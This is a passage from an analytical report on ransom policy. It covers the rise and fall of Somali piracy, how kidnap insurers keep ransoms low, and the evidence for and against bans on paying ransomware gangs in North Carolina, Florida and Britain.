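Captivity became longer, and some of the longest cases ended with fairly small ransoms. In 2012, the owners of two tankers paid $8 million and $9 million and got their ships back within four months. The owner of the Orna paid $600,000 after 674 days, and the pirates released only 13 of the 19 crew. Bellish thinks the longest cases tend to involve poorer owners, possibly without enough insurance. But the pirates released the Leila for $250,000 after only 56 days. The International Chamber of Commerce's *Human cost of Somali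 piracy updated report released* counts at least 1,206 hostages held by pirates during 2011, of whom 35 died.

### Why the hijackings collapsed

Foreign navies began patrolling in 2008, but at first they mainly pushed the attacks elsewhere. In 2009, the patrols lowered the share of attacks that succeeded, according to PortNews, but pirates attacked twice as often over a wider area and captured more ships. They used hijacked vessels as "mother ships" to launch small boats far out at sea. In 2010, attacks in the Gulf of Aden dropped from 117 to 53, according to the International Chamber of Commerce's *Hostage-taking at sea rises to record levels, says IMB*, but the number of hijackings across the region barely changed.

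The decline came in 2011. Pirates captured a ship in 27% of the attacks that the EU mission recorded in 2010, 16% in the first half of 2011 and 11% in the second half. If every captured ship brought in the average ransom, an attack was worth an average of $1.1 million to $1.5 million in 2010 and about $540,000 by late 2011. The pirates' expected gain per attack fell by at least half, even though shipowners were still paying ransoms as before.

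Armed guards fit this timing better than the patrols do. Bellish estimates that about 30% of ships carried private guards in 2011 and at least 50% in 2012. But ships were also improving their other defences, and navies were becoming more aggressive. In August 2011 the industry adopted a new edition of its security guidelines, and many crews could retreat to a "citadel", a secure room where they could wait for help. Bellish credits the combination and says that no single policy could have caused the decline. He also gives a reason to doubt that sailing faster through dangerous waters helped, since shipping companies spent 43% less on extra speed in 2012 than in 2011 and hijackings still fell.

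The success rate in Bellish's figures rose again to 24% in 2012, which complicates the explanation. He thinks this was mainly because more attempted attacks went unreported than in 2011. Another possible reason is that the less skilled pirates had given up.

Changes on land probably mattered less. A pirate gang needs somewhere to anchor a captured ship for months, and the World Bank's *The Pirates of Somalia* (2013) describes how gangs paid officials, clan elders and militias for protection. Removing that protection might have ended piracy for good, but governments hardly tried. More than 99% of the money spent on fighting piracy in 2012 went to suppressing it from year to year, mostly at sea. The sharpest fall came before foreign forces first attacked pirates on land that year, and before police from Puntland, a semi-autonomous region of Somalia, freed the crew of the Iceberg I in December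 after almost three years in captivity. The World Bank also thought the threat of long prison sentences did little to deter recruits, because gangs could easily offer poor young men more money.

Ending hijackings this way was expensive. Piracy cost the world about $6 billion in 2012, almost all of it for protection, while ransoms came to $32 million. A supporter of bans could reasonably say that refusing to pay would have been far cheaper, and a task force of 14 countries wanted to stop pirates from profiting from ransoms. Bellish replies that once pirates hold a crew, simply refusing to pay is not a humanitarian option. The collapse of Somali piracy shows that governments can suppress a ransom business without banning payment. The ransoms may still have done harm, since million-dollar offers probably helped create the business.

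### Why hijackings returned

The World Bank warned in 2013 that patrols and guards would work only while they stayed in place. Hijackings resumed in late 2023, and Sail-World Cruising carried a warning from the International Maritime Bureau in early 2024. The region had at least 15 attacks by late August 2026, compared with five in all of 2025 (Blackburn, 2026, *Incidents of piracy off Somalia surged in 2026*). The 2026 count was the highest since 2013 but far below the peak of about 200 a year.

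The Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, notes that navies had moved ships to the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz. War in the Middle East also sent more merchant ships past Somalia, which NDTV (2026) considers a cause of the increase in attacks. Either change could explain the new attacks. Shipowners could also legally pay ransoms during the quiet decade, so the legality of payment cannot explain why attacks resumed.

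Pirates released the cargo ship Sward and its 17 crew in September 2026, and security sources said someone had paid a ransom. allAfrica's *Somali Pirates Release Hijacked Ship and Crew* (2026) notes that Puntland's security officials and Somalia's federal government gave conflicting accounts of whether ransoms or military pressure had freed hostages in recent cases. Later that month, Puntland's police retook the tanker Honour 25, for which the pirates had reportedly demanded $3 million. The Maritime Executive's *Somali Forces Free Second Tanker Held by Pirates for Five Months* mentions unconfirmed reports that some crew members had died.

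On 28 November, six pirates boarded the container ship Marsa Virgo, and the crew locked themselves in the citadel. The pirates left, and the authorities have not said why. *Pirates Abandon Containership in Gulf of Aden, All Crew Safe* (Schuler, 2026) reports that another gang was still holding the tanker Asana after more than four months.

### How insurers keep ransoms low

A shipowner who overpays to free a crew sooner encourages pirates to demand more from other owners. Shortland's *Governing Kidnap for Ransom* (2017) explains how insurers try to solve this problem. A kidnap insurer reimburses the ransom and sends a consultant to advise the family or employer. It will also have to pay for future kidnappings, so it has a reason to keep ransoms low. But an insurer acting alone might still agree to too high a ransom, because the next victim will probably be another insurer's customer.

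About 20 firms sell kidnap insurance, and all of them insure or reinsure it through Lloyd's of London, a market where insurers operate under common rules. They compete for customers but follow the same negotiating procedure and confidentially tell each other what ransoms kidnappers have accepted. Ransoms vary too much for an insurer to prove in court that a rival deliberately overpaid, but Lloyd's can exclude a firm that breaks the rules (Shortland, *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market*, Good Authority, 2016). An excluded firm would lose the information it needs to set prices.

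Conversable Economist's *The economics of kidnap insurance* (2017) reprints one of Shortland's examples. Kidnappers in Mexico demanded $1 million for a company owner and threatened to mutilate him. The consultant knew that earlier cases in the area had settled for about $100,000. On his advice, the victim's brother offered $40,000, then raised it by smaller and smaller amounts. After 16 days the victim's wife pawned her rings to bring the total to $99,814, and the kidnappers accepted.

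Shrinking increases encourage a kidnapper to settle, because he does best to stop once the next increase is worth less than the cost of waiting for it. Suppose that holding a hostage costs $1,000 a day and the family makes a new offer every four days: $40,000, $70,000, $85,000, $92,500 and $96,250. Waiting for the fourth offer gains the kidnapper $7,500 at a cost of $4,000. Waiting for the fifth gains only $3,750, so he should take the $92,500. If the family had offered that much on the first day, he would have held out, assuming that they had a lot more. Even with haggling, most insured cases end in less than a week, according to Shortland.

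This approach makes kidnapping less profitable without making payment less likely. A near-certain $100,000 is worth much less to a kidnapper than a 24% chance of $5 million, which was roughly what Europeans' kidnappers in the Sahel could expect. Shortland blames such large terrorist ransoms partly on laws that keep insurers out of terrorist cases, which leaves governments to negotiate without a clear budget or any shared rules. But terrorist groups can hide hostages for years and are more willing to kill them, so insurers might not have done as well against them as they do against ordinary criminals.

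Insurers' efforts to keep ransoms down can fail even against ordinary criminals, as they did in Somalia. Many shipowners had kidnap insurance, but the average ransom still doubled in two years. A captured ship loses money every day, so its owner may have been less willing to hold out for a lower ransom than a family with little left to sell.

### Does insurance attract kidnappers?

Kidnap insurance could make the customer a better target, and Italy's law against insuring ransoms reflects this worry. In *Kidnap insurance and its impact on kidnapping outcomes*, Fink and Pingle (2014) model a self-interested kidnapper and family who know everything relevant about each other, including whether the family is insured. They find that insurance benefits a family that dislikes risk, as long as it does not make a kidnapping too much more likely.

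A simple example shows what "too much" can mean. A family has $100,000, faces a 2% chance of a kidnapping, and would have to pay a ransom of $75,000. Economists often represent dislike of risk by measuring well-being as the square root of wealth, here counted in thousands of dollars. The family's average well-being without insurance is then:

**0.98 × √100 + 0.02 × √25 = 9.90**

Full insurance priced to just cover the expected ransom costs $1,500. The family then has $98,500 whether or not there is a kidnapping, and its well-being rises to 9.92. But if being insured raises the chance of a kidnapping to 3%, the price rises to $2,250 and well-being falls to 9.89, which is lower than without insurance. The family is equally well off with or without insurance if being insured raises the chance to about 2.65%. Including the distress of a kidnapping would lower that break-even point.

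Fink and Pingle conclude that families should insure the whole ransom if doing so does not attract kidnappers, and only part of it if it does. When insurance does attract them, the last few thousand dollars of cover make the family a more attractive target but add little security, because most of the ransom is already covered.

Insurance can also save lives in their model, because insured families can afford to pay kidnappers who would otherwise have killed the hostage. According to Shortland's figures, as reported by The Economist, the risk of death during negotiations is 9% for uninsured hostages and 2% for insured ones. If the whole difference is due to insurance, kidnappings could rise from 100 to 450 before deaths exceeded the original nine. The true benefit is probably smaller, since many insured hostages work for large companies that kidnappers expect to pay even without insurance.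 The extra kidnappings would do great harm even if every hostage survived.

Insurers' main reply to the objection is secrecy. Companies are not allowed to tell employees that they are insured, and confirming that a policy exists usually cancels it. Kidnappers in Fink and Pingle's model can single out insured people, which they cannot do if they don't know who is insured. But about three-quarters of the 500 largest American companies insure some of their staff, so kidnappers can make a good guess. Insurers also try to make their customers harder to kidnap, according to *Insurance as Crime Governance*, a report from the British defence research institute RUSI. They may require an employer to hire guards or impose a curfew.

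One underwriter told The Economist in 2018 that the price of kidnap insurance had halved in ten years. The fall is some evidence against the claim that insurance caused a spiral of kidnappings and ransoms, although competition could also have lowered prices. The case that insurers hold down ransoms is fairly strong, but their effect on the number of kidnappings is unknown. Nobody seems to have measured how many there would be without insurance, and much of the evidence comes from firms that profit from selling it.

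### Kidnapping inside the United States

Kidnapping is rare inside the United States, even though families there routinely pay ransoms. Jenkins credits the police and the courts, and adds that, with one exception, domestic terrorist groups never took up kidnapping either. American companies have also paid ransoms abroad, in countries where kidnapping flourished and the police seldom caught anyone. The difference in policing can therefore explain why kidnapping is so much rarer in the United States, but willingness to pay can't.

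Legal payment may even help the police, as the Italian senator Fumagalli Carulli argued, because families have less reason to hide a kidnapping and detectives can trace a gang that negotiates. Jenkins gives no arrest rate for American kidnappers, so it is hard to say how often the police must catch kidnappers before ransoms stop affecting the number of kidnappings.

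## Bans on paying ransomware gangs

The police and courts that keep kidnapping rare inside the United States seldom reach ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's data and sell the key from abroad. Most of the gangs that attack Britain are in Russia, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). Because the chance of capture is close to zero, the chance of payment is the main factor in a gang's expected profit that a government can still change. It would have to fall a long way to make attacks unprofitable. If an attack costs a gang $20,000 and each paying victim hands over $1 million, the gang profits as long as more than one victim in 50 pays.

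### Locked data and stolen data

An attacker often gets into a network with a stolen password, copies the valuable files, looks for backups to destroy and then encrypts what is left, making it unreadable without a key. The victim finds a note that states a ransom or links to a chat page for negotiating one. The attacker often uses software written by someone else. The *Ransomware consultation options assessment* (2025) from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, describes how organised groups supply the software to other criminals for a share of the ransoms.

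The gang can sell both the key and a promise not to publish the copied files. A good backup removes the need for the key but doesn't stop the gang from publishing the files. Suppose a company loses €50,000 for each day its systems are down. If it needs 20 days to rebuild them without the key and eight days with it, the key is worth up to €600,000. If it can restore everything from a backup in six days, the key is worth nothing. But if publication would cost the company €300,000, and paying would cut the chance of it from 90% to 40%, the promise is worth €150,000 with or without a backup.

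Gangs also find it harder to sell a promise not to publish stolen data than a decryption key, because they can prove that they have the key but not that they have deleted the data. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a chat in which the Akira gang asked for $1 million and offered to unlock two or three files as proof. Kidnappers can't keep a hostage they have released, but a ransomware gang can keep copies of the data after the victim pays. If the victim refuses, the gang may still make money by selling the data to other criminals.

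### Who pays, and what they get for it

Meurs, who works for the Dutch police, and his colleagues merged police files with those of an incident-response firm, which helps organisations recover from hacks. Their data covered 481 attacks on organisations between 2019 and the start of 2023. The victims paid in 119 of them (24.7%).

Victims with fully working backups were much less likely to negotiate or pay. Backups that the attackers had ruined, or that restored only part of the data, made no detectable difference. A company that has never tested its backups may therefore be no better off than one with no backups.

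Victims who faced large demands paid more often than victims who faced small ones. The researchers attribute this to selection rather than to higher demands making people pay. Gangs make small, fixed demands of victims who don't seem worth negotiating with, and few of those victims pay. With other victims, the gangs start high and haggle, and those who stay for several rounds tend to be the ones who most need to settle. The researchers also analysed 237 negotiation transcripts from 23 gangs and found that a higher opening demand was associated with a lower chance of payment, after controlling for the number of messages and the size of the discount.

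| Messages exchanged | Negotiations | Victims offered a discount | Median discount | Victims who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 43 | 0% | none | 0% |
| 11–25 | 44 | 23% | 23% | 5% |
| 26–50 | 65 | 46% | 42% | 20% |
| 51–100 | 63 | 73% | 58% | 44% |
| More than 100 | 22 | 86% | 66% | 45% |

Talking may be part of why victims in the table get discounts and pay, but victims who already intend to pay also have more to write about, such as how to send the money and why the key isn't working. In the police data, negotiations that lasted more days were more likely to bring a discount but less likely to end in payment. This is compatible with the table, because a victim can send a hundred messages in two days or stall for a month with ten.

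About a third of the victims in the Akira, Conti and REvil transcripts paid, after average discounts of 22% to 41%. LockBit's average discount was under 8%, and only 7% of its victims paid. The researchers consider LockBit's strategy poor.

In the police data, insured victims were no more likely to pay than others, but they got smaller discounts. Meurs and colleagues suggest that insurance didn't make payment more likely because policies often cover lost business as well as the ransom, so an insured company can also better afford to refuse. Critics, however, accuse insurers of encouraging ransoms, and some gangs search a victim's files for an insurance policy. Victims who hired an incident-response firm were more likely to negotiate and to receive a discount, but their discounts were no larger.

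The gangs usually delivered what victims had paid for. Of the 119 victims who paid, three never received a decryption key, eight received one that came late or only partly worked, and at least nine faced a demand for more money. One organisation paid €10,000, but the gang then said the price was per server, which made the total about €1.3 million. The organisation refused to pay more, and recovery cost it between €2.5 million and €3.5 million. None of the victims who paid was infected again within a year.

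These results come from police files, one firm's clients and chats that became public, so they probably miss many victims who paid quietly. Still, they suggest that a victim without backups often has good reason to pay, as a hostage's family does, and a ban has to outweigh that reason.

### What the American states forbade

North Carolina was the first American state to ban its public bodies from paying ransomware gangs. Several accounts date the law to April 2022, but Ward and Smith's *The Extortion Economy* traces it to a provision in the state budget of November 2021. The law covers state agencies, courts, cities, counties, public schools and the state university, and also forbids them to communicate with the attackers. Rob Main, the state's chief risk officer, told the news site The Record that there are no exceptions (*An inside look into states’ efforts to ban gov’t ransomware payments*).

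The ban on communication makes it easier to keep refusing, because officials who never open the chat can't be talked into a deal. But the law firm Connell Foley points out that victims who never mean to pay can still use a conversation to learn what the attackers took and to gain time to secure the network. The law may also not cover criminals who only steal data and threaten to publish it, a threat that backups don't remove. CPO Magazine notes that the law deals with attacks that encrypt data, and that it is unclear whether it covers theft alone.

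Florida's ban took effect in July 2022. State agencies, counties and municipalities may not pay or "otherwise comply with" a ransom demand, and they must report an attack within 12 hours. StateScoop reports that the ban does not cover schools and universities, which North Carolina's law does.

Few states have followed. By 2024 Tennessee had also restricted payments by public bodies, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2024). Ohio chose a milder rule in 2025, under which local governments may agree to pay only at a public meeting (Dissent, 2025, *Ohio law to require local governments to formally approve ransomware payments*). This should discourage officials who would be ashamed to be seen paying, but a gang can also follow the meeting and learn how desperate the town is.

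A New York bill would have barred public bodies from having someone else, such as an insurer, pay a ransom for them, according to Route Fifty's *North Carolina First State to Prohibit Agencies From Paying Ransoms* (2022). It never reached the Senate floor that year, and a similar bill in Arizona died in committee. Private companies in the United States can generally pay ransoms, unless the money would go to a person or group under sanctions.

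### Did attackers avoid North Carolina and Florida?

State Representative Jake Johnson, who sponsored North Carolina's ban, said it was meant to "take a target off" the state's back. Nobody seems to have published a study of whether it did, either by comparing attacks before and after the law or across states.

There are reasons to expect a small effect. Allan Liska, a ransomware analyst quoted by The Record, found that state bodies were already among the victims least likely to pay, so a ban could not lower their payment rate by much. Attackers also tend to look for weak networks rather than particular places, and a gang may not know or care that the network it breaks into belongs to a county in North Carolina.

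Brett Callow, an analyst at the security company Emsisoft, argued that gangs do better to keep attacking states with bans, because if they left those states alone, other states would pass bans too. But this would require gangs to cooperate. A gang that spends a week attacking a county that can't pay loses that time itself, while every gang benefits if other states are deterred from passing bans, so each would rather leave such attacks to its rivals.

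The blog post *Why The North Carolina Ransomware Law Won’t Help* cites an increase in attacks on towns and cities after American mayors pledged in 2019 not to pay. This is weak evidence against bans, because the pledge was not legally binding and ransomware was spreading elsewhere too. In Britain, where mayors had made no such pledge, reports of ransomware to the data-protection regulator rose from 158 in 2019 to 447 in 2020.

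Florida bars counties and cities from paying ransoms but not school districts, so researchers could do a good study by comparing the change in attacks on the two groups. They would then make the same comparison in a neighbouring state without a ban, in case gangs were losing interest in local governments for some other reason. North Carolina, where the ban also covers schools, would provide a further check.

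Counting the attacks would be the hard part. Both states required public bodies to report attacks under the same laws that banned payment, so official counts could rise even if attacks did not. Counting the victims that gangs name on their websites could also mislead, because gangs mainly name victims who refuse to pay. If a gang steals data from 20 towns and half of them pay, its site may list ten, but if a ban stops them all from paying, it may list 20 for the same number of attacks. News reports and insurance claims would be safer sources if researchers used the same ones throughout.

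They would also need to cover several states, because attacks on one state's public bodies, like kidnappings of Americans, may be too few each year to show a change clearly.

### Britain's plan for hospitals, councils and power stations

On 3 December 2026 the British government announced a broader ban, which would stop the whole public sector and operators of critical national infrastructure, such as power stations and transport hubs, from making ransomware payments. Zorz (2026), in *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs*, reports that it would also cover demands based only on stolen data, and that organisations that broke it could be fined. The ban is not yet law, but ministers plan to include it in a National Security Bill.

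Medium and large organisations outside the ban could still pay, but they would have to report an attack within 72 hours and again after 28 days. The government had earlier proposed that they also notify officials before paying, so that the state could block illegal payments. The announcement did not mention this plan (Martin, 2026, *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*).

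The government cites a public consultation from early 2025 in support of the ban. The Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025) reports that 72% of respondents favoured the ban and 60% expected it to deter attacks on the organisations it covered. These are the opinions of 233 self-selected people and organisations, not evidence about what criminals would do. Among respondents in the public sector or critical infrastructure, 79% expected deterrence, compared with 54% of the others. The first group may know more about attacks on these organisations, or may hope that the ban will protect them.

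In its analysis, the ministry put no monetary value on the benefits of any option. It estimated that the targeted ban would cost £2.1 million over ten years, mostly for running the scheme. It left out the extra disruption to victims who can't buy a decryption key because it thought the evidence was mixed, though this could be the largest cost.

The Home Office also assumed in the same analysis that public bodies already cannot pay ransoms, because the government does not allow central funds to be used for them. If that is right, the ban would make little difference to much of the public sector. It would mainly affect private companies that run infrastructure, and bodies with their own money.

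The ministry sees a low risk that gangs will turn to companies that can still legally pay, because ransomware attacks are opportunistic. But if gangs don't choose victims by whether they can pay, the ban won't deter them from attacking hospitals either.

A ban could still offer some protection if a gang breaks into networks at random and only then decides which victims to pursue, because it could abandon a council that is not allowed to pay. This would work better for hospitals, which anyone can recognise, than for infrastructure companies, because for security reasons the government will not publish a full list of those under the ban. When Martin asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is barred from paying, a government spokesperson did not respond.

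The ban would also take little money from the gangs. Participants at a 2025 RUSI workshop thought Britain probably had only a single-digit percentage of the world's ransomware victims. If it has 5%, and a fifth of those fall under the ban, the gangs would lose about 1% of their income, even if those victims would otherwise have paid as often as everyone else.

### Should a ban cover everyone?

These weaknesses are an argument for a universal ban. If no organisation in a country could pay, attackers would not need a list of those covered by the ban, and they could not switch to a company that was still allowed to pay. A quarter of the respondents to the British consultation wanted an economy-wide ban. The ministry expected such a ban to make payments "dramatically lower" and greatly reduce the incentive to attack in the long term.

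The main objection to a ban is that some victims would go out of business before seeing any long-term benefit. KNP, a British logistics group, blamed a ransomware attack for its insolvency in 2023, when more than 700 people lost their jobs. A company that has no backups and cannot legally buy the decryption key may have to rebuild everything or close. Meurs and colleagues call a ban a "nuclear option" for this reason, and warn that criminals might exploit the stolen data in other ways.

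They suggest a tax or a cap on ransoms instead. Under a 50% tax, a company prepared to spend €150,000 in total could give the gang only €100,000. A cap would strengthen the victim's bargaining position, because the victim could truthfully say the law forbids paying more. McDermott Will & Emery's *Ransomware* describes a similar American bill, which would have stopped financial institutions from paying more than $100,000 without permission from federal law enforcement. But a cap might raise small ransoms, because gangs could treat the legal maximum as the normal price. They already mention regulators' fines when they set their demands.

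Sanctions already partly ban ransom payments, including those by private companies. Britain has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024, and paying them is illegal. But the authorities didn't open their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions until 2026. Victims can't always tell who is behind the chat page where they negotiate. A universal ban might have just as little effect without better enforcement.

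**Hospitals** are the hardest case for any ban, because saving a few days by paying can matter a great deal to a patient waiting for surgery. In 2024 attackers disrupted Synnovis, which runs laboratory tests for London hospitals. By late September, two hospital trusts had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. Supporters of refusal can argue that paying does not restore a hospital's systems at once. One company in the Dutch data paid €300,000 within two hours, waited two days for a working key and was down for nine days in all. However, about nine in ten of the Dutch victims who paid got a key that worked from the start.

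Victims who pay a ransom must still clean their networks, replace weak equipment and make up for lost work, so the common comparison between the ransom and the recovery bill exaggerates the cost of refusing. Atlanta in 2018 and Baltimore in 2019, for example, refused demands of less than $100,000 each and then spent millions of dollars on recovery. Redcar and Cleveland, an English council, estimated its losses from a 2020 attack at about £8.7 million. Industry research cited by the Home Office found in 2023 that, excluding the ransom, attacks cost victims who paid an average of $5.06 million and those who did not $5.17 million. The two groups may have suffered different attacks, so the true saving from paying could be larger or smaller than this $110,000 difference.

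One compromise is to allow payment in emergencies. A bill that Pennsylvania's Senate approved in January 2022 would have let public bodies pay if the governor had declared a disaster and authorised the payment, according to JD Supra's *Not in My Backyard*. Of the British respondents, 43% favoured exceptions and 40% opposed them.

A waiver gives attackers a reason to cause the kind of emergency that would justify one. If hospitals got a waiver in one attack out of ten and then paid $2 million, an attack on a hospital would be worth $200,000 on average, ten times the cost assumed earlier. Israel faced the same commitment problem over the schoolchildren at Maalot. A government could make waivers rare and hard to predict, but it can't promise both never to give in and to save every patient. It could reduce this conflict by paying for hospitals' backups and spare laboratory capacity before an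 attack.

Critics worry most about **hidden payments** where the law punishes the victim. Liska describes how a school could pay through an incident-response firm and record the ransom as part of the firm's monthly fee. The gang would have proof of an illegal payment and could demand more money to keep quiet about it. The Home Office replies that most reputable cryptocurrency brokers would refuse to handle a banned payment. That would stop some victims from paying, but others might use a less reputable broker or ask a foreign parent company to pay. Several respondents to the consultation feared that penalties would also discourage victims from reporting attacks.

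Public bodies have budgets, auditors and many employees who might talk, so they would probably find it harder to hide a ransom than a family in Calabria did. A small private firm would find it much easier than a public body. This is a practical reason to begin a ban with the public sector, even though the effect on gangs' income is small.

### If fewer victims pay but attacks continue

Estimates of the payment rate vary widely, partly because they measure different things. The Dutch figure is 24.7%, and about 22% of the victims in the 237 transcripts paid. The Home Office used a range of 11% to 33% and took the midpoint, 22%, as its central estimate. The low figure comes from Trend Micro, a security company. The high one is a National Crime Agency estimate of the share of British victims who engaged with the criminals, and many victims who negotiate never pay.

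The amounts are easier to follow than the rate. Coveware, a company that negotiates with gangs on behalf of victims, reported an average payment of $6,000 in the third quarter of 2018 and $1.13 million in the second quarter of 2025. Its figures cover only victims who hire it, and a few very large ransoms can raise the average. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, found $1.1 billion in ransomware payments worldwide in 2023. It can count only payments to accounts it has linked to criminals, so the true total was probably higher.

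Counts of attacks are no more reliable. British organisations reported 1,253 ransomware incidents to the data-protection regulator in 2023, up from 739 in 2022. But 511 of those reports came in a single quarter, just after an attack on Capita, a contractor that handled pension data for many organisations, and many of them may concern that one attack. The regulator received 600 reports in the first nine months of 2024, about the same as in the same months of 2022. Many victims also don't report attacks; Meurs and colleagues cite an estimate that about 40% of Dutch business victims go to the police.

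Zorz notes that ransomware payments have been falling for some time. Even if attacks have not fallen with them, that would not show that refusing to pay fails to deter gangs, because the payment rate may still be far above the level at which gangs would stop. By Coveware's figures, an attack in 2018 would have brought in only $6,000 on average even if every victim had paid. If a quarter of victims pay $1.13 million each, an attack brings in about $280,000. This comparison is rough because the rate and the amount come from different groups of victims, but the growth in ransoms could easily outweigh a large fall in the share of victims who pay.

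A lower payment rate could increase the number of attacks for a while. A gang that needs 25 ransoms a year to cover its salaries must attack 50 victims if half of them pay, and 100 if a quarter do. As long as each attack is cheap, the gang may respond to refusals by attacking more often, and only later would gangs close or new criminals decide not to join. Counts based on gangs' websites might also overstate the increase, because victims who refuse to pay are more likely to be listed there.

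In the meantime, refusing to pay would still leave the gangs less money for new tools and recruits. But a ban cannot explain a fall in payments where no ban applied. Better backups could have caused the fall, as could police operations such as the one against LockBit in 2024. After that operation, many of the criminals who used LockBit's software earned nothing.

Britain's reporting duty could provide better figures, at least for medium and large organisations, depending on when it starts. If reporting and the ban begin on the same day, researchers will have no reliable payment rate from before the ban to compare with the later one. Starting the reports a year earlier would provide that baseline.

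## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The last column of the table rates how well the evidence separates the effect of refusing or paying from the effects of other factors.

| Case | Who could not do what | Did they obey? | Attacks | Victims | Main rival explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, 1969–70 | No rule; the government freed prisoners | – | Continued with larger demands, then ended | Ambassadors came home | Police destroyed the groups | Weak |
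| Uruguay, 1970–72 | Government refused to free prisoners | Yes, but others reportedly paid | Continued until 1972 | One American killed, others held for months | Army crushed the guerrillas | Weak |
| Argentina, early 1970s | Government refused; companies could not pay | Government yes, companies no | Shifted to executives, then ended | Companies bought many back | Companies had more cash; repression | Weak |
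| Italy, from 1991 | Households could not use their assets; outsiders could not help pay | Partly | About 12 a year before, 5 after | Captivity perhaps shorter; deaths unclear | Policing and the drug trade | Weak |
| Colombia, 1993 | Families could not negotiate or raise a ransom | Unknown; the main rules lasted ten months | Below early 1992, above late 1992 | No usable figures | Security forces; hidden cases | Very weak |
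| Nigeria, from 2022 | Unclear whether families may pay terrorists | Unknown | Mass abductions continued | No usable figures | Unreliable counts | None |
| US and Britain, since 2001 | Governments refuse; British families may not pay terrorists | Mostly | No clear difference from countries that pay | Jihadists killed 47% of Americans and 32% of Britons | Hostility; numbers of people at risk | Moderate on deaths, weak on deterrence |
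| Sahel, from 2013 | G8 governments promised not to pay terrorists | Reportedly not | Shifted from foreigners to local people | Most French hostages came home | Growth of the armed groups; fewer foreigners | Moderate that paying encourages |
| Somalia, 2009–13 | Nobody; shipowners could pay | – | Fell from 46 hijackings a year to none | Captivity grew longer | Armed guards and navies | Fairly strong that piracy can collapse despite ransoms |
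| North Carolina and Florida, from 2022 | Many public bodies could not pay ransomware gangs | Unknown; few paid before | No study | No study | Changes in reporting | None |

No single rule in these cases covered everyone who could pay, lasted for years and clearly stopped most payments, so supporters of a thorough ban can fairly say that nobody has tested one. Whether it would work depends largely on who could still pay, whether anyone could see the payments, what attackers gained besides money, whether they had other targets and how likely the police were to catch them.

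### Who can still pay, and who would know

In 1976, Croatian separatists hijacked an American airliner and demanded that five newspapers publish their manifesto. Jenkins recounts that the newspapers agreed and the US government did not interfere. The government kept to its no-concessions policy, but the hijackers still got their publicity. Companies in Argentina similarly made concessions that the government did not, and Italy's law deliberately left room for families to do so by exempting close relatives from punishment.

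Each possible payer also has a reason to pay and let others refuse. Sandler and Arce illustrate this problem with military strikes on terrorists, and their numbers also work for ransoms. Suppose that a country's refusal to pay brings safety worth 4 to itself and 4 to its neighbour, but the country loses 6 because some of its hostages die. If both refuse, each gains 2 (4 + 4 − 6). If only one refuses, it loses 2 and its neighbour gains 4. Each country is better off paying whatever the other does, so both pay and neither gains. A treaty with penalties could change that, but the G8 promise had no penalties.

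Penalties would also require someone to detect the payments. Barbieri and Mete say that Italian families reported almost all kidnappings, yet nobody can document when the state used secret funds to end them. A secret ransom is the worst case for a ban because prosecutors may never learn of it, but the kidnappers know they were paid. Insurers at Lloyd's know more about one another's ransoms, which helps them keep the amounts down.

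Secrecy can also make refusal look more effective than it was. In 1985, kidnappers in Beirut seized four Soviet diplomats and killed one. A story spread that Soviet agents had cut off the ear of a relative of the kidnappers' leader and sent it to the kidnappers, who then released the other three. Soviet officials later told Jenkins that Moscow had instead pressed Syria to stop attacking the Sunni group on whose behalf the kidnappers had acted, and that Iran had pressed that group's leader to give way. If the officials were telling the truth, a diplomatic bargain freed the hostages in a case that Americans admired as a triumph of toughness.

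### What attackers want, and whom else they can attack

A ransom ban does not deter kidnappers who want something other than money. Father Martin Jenco, an American priest, spent 18 months as a hostage in Lebanon in the 1980s. His captors wanted the release of comrades imprisoned in Kuwait, and holding Americans also protected them from American retaliation. The Catholic Church was unwilling to pay, but according to Jenkins, the kidnappers did not want its money.

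Italy had both kinds of kidnapping at once. Jenkins counts 487 ransom kidnappings by criminal gangs between 1970 and 1982, and 25 political ones, 17 of them by the Red Brigades, a left-wing terrorist group. In 1978 the Red Brigades kidnapped Aldo Moro, a former prime minister, and demanded freedom for 13 comrades on trial. The government refused, and the Red Brigades murdered him. The refusal did not deter them, and in 1981 they kidnapped four more Italians and an American general. The political kidnappings ended after commandos rescued the general, but by then arrests and defections were already breaking up the group.

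Even gangs that mainly want money can gain from kidnapping in other ways. Barbieri and Mete describe how the 'Ndrangheta could use a very short kidnapping to frighten a businessman who would not work with it, or a landowner who would not sell. Ransomware gangs are closer to the purely commercial attackers that the theory of refusal assumes, although they can also sell stolen data.

They can easily find other victims, though, and so could most of the kidnappers. Argentina's guerrillas moved from officials to executives, and jihadists in the Sahel moved from Europeans to villagers. Sandler and Arce describe how two countries facing the same terrorists can both spend heavily on protection, each trying to push the attacks onto the other, without making the terrorists any less likely to attack. A refusal that only redirects attacks doesn't reduce them either, but it may still be worthwhile if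 the new targets are harder to attack or yield less money.

### The chance of capture

Most of the large falls in the table came after attacking became riskier or harder. In South America, Italy and Somalia, someone was still paying or had recently paid when the attacks declined.

The effects of policing and payment are easier to separate in the United States, where ransom kidnapping was fairly common in the 1920s and 1930s. After the kidnapping and death of the aviator Charles Lindbergh's infant son, Congress made it a federal crime to take a kidnap victim across state lines. The government did not try to stop families from paying, and the FBI used the families' contact with the kidnappers to gather information. Jenkins says that arrest rates approached 100%, convictions came easily, and professional criminals gave up the crime as too risky. He gives no yearly figures, and penalties rose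 at the same time, but if families went on paying, a fall in payments cannot explain why these criminals stopped.

Unlike arrests, longer prison sentences can endanger hostages. Detotto and colleagues found that a larger share of Italian hostages died after the penalty for kidnapping rose. Police cannot reach most ransomware gangs, so the American remedy of arrest is unavailable against them. The Strategist's *To pay or not to pay?* extends the case against ransoms from kidnapping to ransomware, but few of the kidnapping cases show the crime declining because victims stopped paying.

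### Why paying can encourage attacks when refusing does not deter them

"Concessions encourage kidnapping" and "a declared refusal deters kidnapping" are different claims, though they sound alike. The first is about what kidnappers learn when somebody pays a ransom, and the second is about what they learn from an announcement, which is easy to make and which governments have often gone back on.

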